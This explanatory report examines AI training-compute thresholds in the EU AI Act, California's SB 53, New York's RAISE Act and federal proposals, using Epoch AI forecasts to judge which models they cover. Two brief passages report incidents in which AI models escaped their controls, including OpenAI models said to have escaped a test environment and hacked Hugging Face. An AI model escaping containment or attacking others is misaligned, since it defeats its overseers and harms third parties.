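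The last step is to divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, about 90% of it went to models at least a tenth the size of the largest. The result depends heavily on the largest model's share. If that model uses half of all training compute, at most one other developer can train a model of the same size, but if it uses 5%, there could be 20 models of that size.

The table compares the forecasts with projections from Epoch AI for 10^26 FLOP. The ranges from Kumar and Manning are 90% intervals.

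| Source | Models counted | Date | Median or central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erben and colleagues | Above 10^25 | August 2025 to August 2026 | – | 25–2,007 |
| Kumar and Manning | Above 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Kumar and Manning | Within a factor of ten of the largest | Each year, 2025–2028 | 14–16 | 6–35 |
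| Epoch AI | Above 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | – |
| Epoch AI | Above 10^26 | Start of 2030 | Over 200 | – |

The two forecasts for 10^26 are compatible. Steady growth between Epoch AI's two figures would give about 106 models at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's interval. But every forecast in the table uses Epoch AI's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

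Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP could well be too low, because it is based on Epoch AI's database of notable models. By 2028, the largest models may use thousands of times more training compute than a model at that threshold. Few models that far behind will set records or attract enough attention to enter the database.

The AI Act could cover more or fewer models than Kumar and Manning count. Some Chinese models may never reach the European market, and developers might avoid releasing models there because of the rules. But companies that substantially modify someone else's model could take on duties of their own, and the count leaves them out.

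### What a regulator can do with the range

A range from 25 to 2,007 models is nearly useless for planning staffing levels. In July 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people. The unit would have more than one person per model if there were 25 models, but each person would be responsible for about 56 if there were 2,007. At Kumar and Manning's median of 165, each person would have between four and five.

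These ratios overstate the burden if the unit doesn't examine every model closely. The AI Act requires providers to evaluate their own models, so officials could read the providers' reports and investigate a few models in depth. Erben and colleagues refer to "conformity assessments", but the Act requires those for high-risk AI systems, not for general-purpose models. Their argument about limited capacity still has merit, because even checking hundreds of reports takes time.

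The wide range is a better argument for a threshold that moves with the frontier. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule covering models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model would catch about 15 new models a year, even as the number above 10^25 FLOP keeps growing. A regulator could plan for that caseload without knowing how fast compute will grow.

The Commission needs forecasts less than outsiders do because providers have had to notify it of models above the threshold since August 2025. It can count these notifications, though it would miss any provider that failed to report.

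### Would 10^26 catch the right models?

Erben and colleagues mainly recommend a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a focus on the top 10 to 20 models, but the two recommendations do not match well when applied to Epoch AI's list. The list gives compute estimates for 25 of its 33 models. For the other eight, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch AI says only that they are probably above 10^25 FLOP. The table shows how many models on the list each threshold would cover.

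| Threshold (FLOP) | Models with an estimate at or above it | If all eight others are also above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 25 | 33 |
| 3 × 10^25 | 12 | 20 |
| 5 × 10^25 | 6 | 14 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 10 |

In mid-2025, a threshold of about 3 × 10^25 would have come closest to the target. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 had compute estimates that reached 10^26, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. If Epoch AI's projection is right, about 30 models will reach 10^26 by the start of 2027, so the proposed threshold would have gone from too high to too low within about 18 months. This supports the advice to review the threshold often more strongly than it supports the choice of 10^26.

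A more serious problem is that most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, fall below 10^26 FLOP. If the Commission had followed the recommendation, the presumption would not have covered them, and officials would have had to designate them individually.

Erben and colleagues anticipated this danger. They assumed that training compute was growing faster than algorithms were improving, but stressed that the evidence was uncertain. They wrote that the threshold might have to be lowered if algorithmic progress became the faster of the two. Kaplan's statement that algorithms have driven most of the recent gains in capability suggests that this shift may be happening.

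### Jack Clark's prediction

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark of Anthropic predicted on the basis of cost that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and AI systems than it had expected when it drafted the law.

Clark assumed H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic, at $2 an hour per chip. Performing 10^25 FLOP would cost $6.9 million, or about $10.4 million after adding 50% for faults and failed attempts. On the same basis, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $104 million. Clark reasoned that very few companies had spent $100 million on one training run, while many had spent more than $10 million. Clark guessed that the French company Mistral was among those that had spent more than $10 million.

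Epoch AI later estimated that two Mistral models were above the threshold, at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The number of models above the threshold rose from about four at the time of the political agreement to 33 roughly 18 months later, so Clark was probably right about AI systems.

The evidence on companies is weaker. The 33 models come from only 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Some of the 12 may not offer their models in Europe. The number of companies matters because a company that releases five large models can use much of the same safety process for each, and regulators can deal with the same staff. Confirming whether the prediction came true would require a record of how many companies the drafters expected.

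### What the Commission has done

In July 2025, the Commission published its guidelines on which providers have obligations. They use a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, along with the kinds of output a model can produce, to help identify general-purpose models. An earlier draft had set the threshold at 10^22, and raising it narrowed the scope considerably.

Providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP have basic duties, such as documentation. Above 10^25 FLOP, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider has heavier duties. GPT-3, at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would pass the first threshold but fall far short of the second. The reported compute of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 is below both.

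The lower figure matches Epoch AI's cutoff for "large-scale" models, but the Commission may not have taken it from there. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* says that some regulatory frameworks already use the figure. Biden's 2023 executive order, for instance, applied it to models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

The guidelines could not change the 10^25 threshold. EU legislators could have changed it in 2026, when they passed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The text from the Council of the EU (2026) amends Articles 50 and 56 but not Article 51, which sets the threshold. It also gives the Commission several new powers to adopt delegated acts, but none concerns the compute threshold.

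The 10^25 threshold almost certainly still applies in December 2026. The Commission doesn't appear to have used its power to change it, despite the calls for an update that Bertuzzi reported in the spring.

The Commission has focused on enforcement instead. Its powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, the AI Office has sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about recent incidents in which models escaped their controls. The scientific panel contributed questions. Its first areas of work include cyber risk and loss of control, and members can propose other topics, which could include the threshold.

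### Twelve models, thirty models and 44-fold growth

*Epoch AI May 2026* (2026), an article on the compliance news site Tech Jacks Solutions, reported that the number of models above 10^25 FLOP had risen from 12 on 20 April to more than 30 on 2 May 2026. It also reported that frontier training compute had grown about 44-fold a year since 2023, compared with 3.8-fold a year from 2010 to 2022. The article credited Epoch AI for all of these figures but acknowledged that it had no working link to the source.

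The figure of more than 30 models is correct but was not new. Kumar and Manning had reported about 30 a year earlier, and Epoch AI's list of 33 shows the situation in mid-2025. The figure of 12 may be the number of developers on that list, which the site could have mistaken for the number of models. No source confirms this, but it would explain why the count seemed to more than double in 12 days.

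The growth rate of 44 times a year is clearly wrong. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020. At 44 times a year, it would grow by a factor of about 85,000 in three years. Starting from GPT-4, that would mean a training run of 1.7 × 10^30 FLOP in 2026, more than 3,000 times the estimate for Grok 4 and over eight times what Epoch AI considers likely to be feasible by 2030.

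The site's figure of 44 is most likely missing a decimal point, because Epoch AI has also published a rate of 4.4 times a year since 2010. If the figure were 4.4, the "structural break" that the site described would almost disappear, because the site's figure for the earlier period is close to Epoch AI's own estimate of about 4.

Tech Jacks Solutions warned that it couldn't explain the jump in the count and that a change of method might have caused it. Its follow-up, *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026), dropped the claim about how quickly the number had risen. But it called the 44-fold growth "confirmed", partly because the figure had appeared several times in the site's own coverage.

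The site told compliance teams that anyone still using the figure of 12 had outdated information about the scope of the law. A provider's duties don't depend on how many other models are above the threshold, so the wrong count is more likely to mislead officials than providers. If 18 models had crossed the threshold in 12 days, there would be a strong case for raising it urgently, whereas a count that passed 30 a year earlier leaves time for an ordinary review.

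## Compute thresholds in the United States

American laws and rules have mostly set their compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European figure. The Biden administration introduced the threshold in October 2023, and California later copied the wording almost exactly. Epoch AI's data has played a larger part in arguments about whether the threshold is set at the right level than in the documents that set it.

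| Measure | Threshold (FLOP) | What applies above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| AI diffusion rule | 10^26 | Export licences for closed model weights | Dropped in May 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports, with more duties for companies earning over $500 million | In force |
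| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Similar duties, with the same revenue test | Enacted |
| Draft federal bill backed by Anthropic | 10^25 | Duties for large developers | Under revision |

### The executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order required any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about its training plans, how it protected the model's weights and the results of its safety tests. This threshold was to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined technical conditions, which the Secretary could keep updating. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its reporting rule.

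No publicly known model had reached the threshold by May 2024, and *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) found none in use that met it in July 2024. On Epoch AI's list from mid-2025, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates of 10^26 FLOP or more, and both came out after Trump revoked the order. Judging by public estimates, no released model crossed the threshold while the order was in force. The order could still have affected companies, because it also required them to report planned models.

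The order doesn't explain why the figure is 10^26. Hooker wrote that none of the policies using compute thresholds had justified its choice of number.

Epoch AI's data could have suggested the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of that. If the compute used in the largest runs grew four- to fivefold a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, it would reach 10^26 FLOP between March and May 2024. An official looking at an Epoch AI chart in October 2023 could therefore have chosen 10^26 as the next round number, above every existing model but likely to be reached within months.

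The White House also had better sources. In July 2023 it had negotiated voluntary safety commitments with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other developers. These covered models more powerful than the current frontier, with GPT-4 listed as an example of that frontier. A threshold just above GPT-4 would express the same idea in FLOP, and OpenAI could have told officials how much compute it had used. Outside researchers had also proposed compute thresholds that year.

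Epoch AI's estimate would also have been an unreliable basis for the decision. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its current interval for GPT-4 implies about a 22% chance that the model was already above 10^26. Showing that the order's figure was based on Epoch AI's data would require a drafter's account or an explicit statement in a working paper, because the order has no footnotes and the fit between the number and the data isn't enough evidence.

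### The dispute over compute as a proxy for risk

In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend training compute as a first filter, though they accept that it doesn't measure danger directly. Regulators would look more closely at models above the threshold, and tests of each model's capabilities would then determine which safeguards it needs.

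Compute works well as a threshold measure because it is known early and outsiders can check it. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore occupy about 40,000 such chips for three months, which would be hard for a cloud provider to miss. Evading the threshold is also difficult because a developer that cuts compute to stay below it will usually get a weaker model.

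A chart in the paper plots the growth of training compute, about fourfold a year, alongside the American and European thresholds. The paper cites Epoch AI for the growth rate and argues that the exact counting method isn't critical, because at that rate a twofold counting error changes the date when the largest runs cross a threshold by only six months. The method matters more for a company whose model is within a factor of two of the threshold, because it would decide whether the law applies.

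Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, doubts that the filter will catch the right models. Hooker argues that the link between compute and risk is changing quickly because better data and methods let developers get more out of each operation. Some harms, such as producing toxic text and memorizing private information, also increase with model size but already appear in models far below either threshold.

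As evidence, Hooker points to small models that beat large ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. The gap in compute is much smaller than the gap in size, because Llama was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. The standard formula for training compute gives 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Llama still used only about a fifth of Falcon's compute, and it came out about seven months later.

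Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with one that adjusts each year to the models released, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update thresholds and add other measures, but they object that Hooker misrepresents the existing rules and the purpose of thresholds. Their objection is fair for the executive order, which mainly required reports. However, a first filter has to catch the dangerous models, because regulators may never test the ones it misses.

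The two sides disagree about how quickly the threshold will become less effective as a filter. Heim and Koessler expected any weakening to be gradual. But their paper includes an estimate that improvements made after pretraining can raise a model's capabilities as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Fine-tuning usually uses about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and at most 14% in the cases they knew of. A model pretrained with 10^25 FLOP could therefore perform like one trained with 10^26, while the compute counted toward the threshold barely changed.

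They recommended counting only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning used little compute. That was a reasonable simplification in 2024, but it is much less reasonable now that developers use large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's later *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports Hooker on the speed of change. It found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Three of its four measures showed the acceleration, and the fourth showed none. Epoch AI cautions that several things changed in the same few months, including heavier reinforcement learning and the use of more compute to answer each question. Training thresholds don't count compute used to answer questions.

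Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using 10^25 FLOP about 15 months later. By December 2026, it would take roughly 4 × 10^23 FLOP to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed the order. The estimate is an average for leading models, and extending it over three years is risky. But even if the compute needed fell only threefold each year, the figure would be about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below both thresholds.

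A threshold fixed in a statute therefore needs regular updating, which may mean lowering it. Compute can still serve as a filter, because it is the only number regulators can get before training starts.

### The AI diffusion rule

In January 2025, in the Biden administration's last days, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, published a rule on the spread of advanced AI. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Open-weight models were exempt, since anyone can already download them.

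The rule exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if they exceeded 10^26 FLOP, because controlling them would achieve little once anyone could download a better model. The exemption had no effect at first because the leading open-weight model by compute, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If open models had kept pace with fourfold to fivefold annual growth in training compute, one would have passed 10^26 FLOP in early 2025, and the effective threshold would have begun to rise.

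Epoch AI says that the bureau cited its data. A moving threshold of this kind needs a public record of which open models exist and how much compute they used, and Epoch AI's database is the obvious source. But the data played a limited role in choosing 10^26, because the executive order had used that figure 15 months earlier. The data could have supported keeping the figure or helped the bureau judge how many models the rule would affect. The citation would show a larger influence only if the bureau had explained that it would have chosen a different number without the data.

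The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. It said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with other countries. Neither objection depends on how accurate the compute estimates are.

### How 10^26 entered California's law

The wording of the compute threshold in California's SB 53 almost certainly came from the executive order, probably through SB 1047. Both the order and SB 53 refer to models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", whereas Epoch AI and the AI Index measure training compute in floating-point operations and don't mention integers.

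The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its September 2025 analysis that SB 53 draws inspiration from SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the report of an expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047.

In the veto message, Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for regulating only the largest and most expensive models, and refused to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The trackers publish roughly this kind of analysis. The expert group was also well placed to use the trackers' work. Fei-Fei Li, one of its three leaders, co-directs Stanford HAI, and Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer, uses Epoch AI's materials in talks.

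The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), did not recommend a specific threshold. It argued that no single threshold suits every purpose and praised the EU for letting officials consider other measures, such as benchmark results and the number of users. It said legislators should allow both a threshold's value and its metric to be changed.

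SB 53 follows this advice only in part, because its final version still uses a single compute threshold to define a frontier model. Earlier versions let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered, but legislators removed that power. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. The committee noted that the compute needed to build a dangerous model may fall as training becomes more efficient, and that the department could recommend criteria based on capabilities.

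The law resembles Heim and Koessler's design in one respect. It uses compute to determine which models it covers, then requires the largest developers to explain how they judge whether a covered model is dangerous. The second step comes from an earlier round of amendments, in which the committee required developers to set capability thresholds in their safety plans.

The committee's analysis does use tracker data, but indirectly. The committee wrote that some models would use roughly 100 times more compute by 2026 than in 2023, "a figure set to grow to 10,000x by 2030". Its footnote cites the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which relies largely on Epoch AI for its compute figures. The committee left out the report's condition that recent trends continue, and it described the 10,000-fold increase as "set" to happen, whereas the report presented it as feasible.

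The numbers served as background on how fast AI is advancing, and the committee did not apply them to the threshold. At 100 times GPT-4's estimated compute, the largest models would be at 20 times the threshold in the law's first year. Whether legislators should then raise the threshold depends on whether they want to cover only the very largest models or every model above some level of danger.

The committee also described SB 1047's threshold as 10^26 operations "per second", the same mistake as in the British government's Bletchley paper. The definition in SB 53 itself is correct.

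### Which models SB 53 covers

The committee gave four examples of modern frontier models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. In mid-2025, two models had public estimates of 10^26 FLOP or more, and none of these four was one of them. DeepSeek trained R1 from V3, which used far less compute than 10^26 FLOP, so R1, at least, is probably not a frontier model under the bill.

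The final text, in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, requires developers to count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. This avoids the main weakness of counting pretraining alone, but it doesn't help with models that need less compute overall. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, a count that includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

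Those models could therefore fall outside much of the law even though Anthropic itself is covered. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, one model above the threshold. But the duties to publish transparency reports and report serious incidents apply to releases of frontier models and incidents involving them. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving their other models but doesn't require it.

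Legislators knew that the threshold might become inadequate. The law's opening findings, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), state that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that further legislation may then be needed. Legislators were probably thinking more of smaller companies than of a leading developer whose newest models need less compute.

The first public failure of California's AI safety law involved its threshold for reporting incidents, not its compute threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to KQED, the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI hadn't released. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the incident didn't meet the state's reporting threshold.

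That "threshold" probably refers to harm, not compute. SB 53 requires a report on a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and its definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. This reading fits OpenAI's proposal, reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, to extend the law to conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 without changing the definition of an incident would not have made the hack reportable.

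California is considering a much stricter system. A state report in November 2026 recommended mandatory safety standards, independent testing during training and the power to shut models down in an emergency, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The basic standards would apply to "all AI companies". If "all" is meant literally, the compute threshold will matter less for those standards, but officials would still have to decide which models need the most expensive tests.

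### New York, Illinois and the spread of the number

New York's RAISE Act now uses the same two tests as California's SB 53: 10^26 operations for the model and $500 million in revenue for the largest developers. The documented influence on each law's scope is another law, which for the RAISE Act is SB 53.

Developers do the same compute calculation to find out whether the two laws apply, but the laws set different deadlines for reporting safety incidents. New York allows 72 hours, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. California normally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

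Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. A shared definition spares developers from having to count compute in several ways, but it also makes a provisional number from 2023 harder to change. If California lowers its threshold and New York doesn't, a model could be a frontier model in California but not in New York.

California's decision could therefore have effects well beyond the state. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes this argument about how California puts SB 53 into practice. Its authors include Scott Singer, who helped write the expert group's report, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who was one of the group's leaders, and Stephen Clare, who was a lead writer of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Their expertise is an advantage, but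 some of them helped design the approach they support, so their support isn't an independent check on it.

### Anthropic's draft bill and the fight over 10^25

In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had written. The draft sets the threshold for large developers at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in SB 53. In 2025, experts advising the European Commission's science service had recommended raising a threshold from 10^25 to 10^26.

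Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company had written its existing policy proposals as a bill because policymakers wanted to see what that would look like. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino as saying that Anthropic had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices. Cimino's explanation does not address the choice of 10^25.

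Critics attacked the draft for opposite reasons. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic agreed to revise it. Their concern was the government's power to block models, which it could use only against a threat of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). SB 53 uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk.

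David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to the bill's compute threshold in a post on 17 October, asking, "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" (reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

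Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, saying that 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading frontier models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. EconoTimes names no source for the 10^27 figure.

Epoch AI's highest estimate, for Grok 4, is 50 times the proposed threshold. If the largest training run had grown fourfold a year from Grok 4's release, it would have passed 10^27 around January 2026. Sacks's figure is therefore plausible for the most compute-intensive model of late 2026, but it looks like a rounded estimate or a projection, and no developer has confirmed it.

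Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, answered that a higher threshold would miss powerful models. He had access to company records showing that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below 10^26 FLOP. Some of those models advanced the frontier, so a threshold of 10^27, or even SB 53's 10^26, would exclude models that most people would call leading.

Sacks and McCandlish could both be right about the numbers, because they describe different models. The largest training runs may well use around 10^27 FLOP while some of the most capable models use less than a tenth of that. Sacks's "leading" models are the ones at the top of a compute chart. But a safety law is meant to find dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic's disclosure is much better evidence for that purpose than a trend in the largest runs.

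Anthropic's disclosure shows that a threshold of 10^26 is too high to cover those models, but it doesn't establish 10^25 as the right replacement, because Anthropic gave no totals for individual models. If most used around 8 × 10^25, a threshold of 5 × 10^25 would cover them and exempt more small developers than 10^25 would.

Epoch AI's efficiency estimate offers some independent support for a large reduction. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a threshold of 10^25 at the start of 2027 would cover about the same capabilities as 10^26 did when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, so Anthropic's bill would roughly restore the original scope of California's law. This argument assumes legislators want to keep regulating the same capabilities, even after society has had time to adapt to them.

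### Would 10^25 burden startups?

As for Sacks's argument about cost, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million on rented H100 chips, which a well-funded startup can afford. If the price of compute keeps falling by about 30% a year, the same run will cost less than $5 million in three years. More companies will therefore cross a fixed threshold, even if none gets closer to the frontier.

"Most of Silicon Valley" is nevertheless a big exaggeration for the near future. In mid-2025, only 12 developers worldwide had models on Epoch AI's list of those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Most software startups build products on other companies' models and never train models on that scale.

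A law can also protect small companies by combining a compute threshold with a revenue test. SB 53 uses compute to identify the models and revenue to decide which developers carry the heaviest duties. Under a $500 million revenue test, lowering the threshold to 10^25 would mainly add models from large companies. Anthropic's draft applies its threshold to large developers, so the strength of Sacks's objection depends heavily on how the final bill defines "large" and which duties remain for everyone else.

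Both sides also have interests at stake. A threshold of 10^25 would bring more of Anthropic's models under regulation, but Anthropic is rich and could bear the cost more easily than a small competitor, which is Sacks's complaint. A threshold near 10^27 could exempt startups' models and most of Anthropic's.

### The other federal bills

Members of Congress had put forward three broader proposals by early December 2026, none of which is law. Representative Lori Trahan's updated FRONTIER Act adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

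Coverage of these bills has focused on who would regulate AI and with what powers, and we can't assume that any of them adopts SB 53's threshold of 10^26 or Anthropic's 10^25. Evaluators inside a company could see its compute records and test results directly, so they would need outside estimates much less. But a regulator still has to decide which companies to send evaluators to, and if a developer hasn't yet reported anything, the regulator may have only a public estimate of its training compute to start from.
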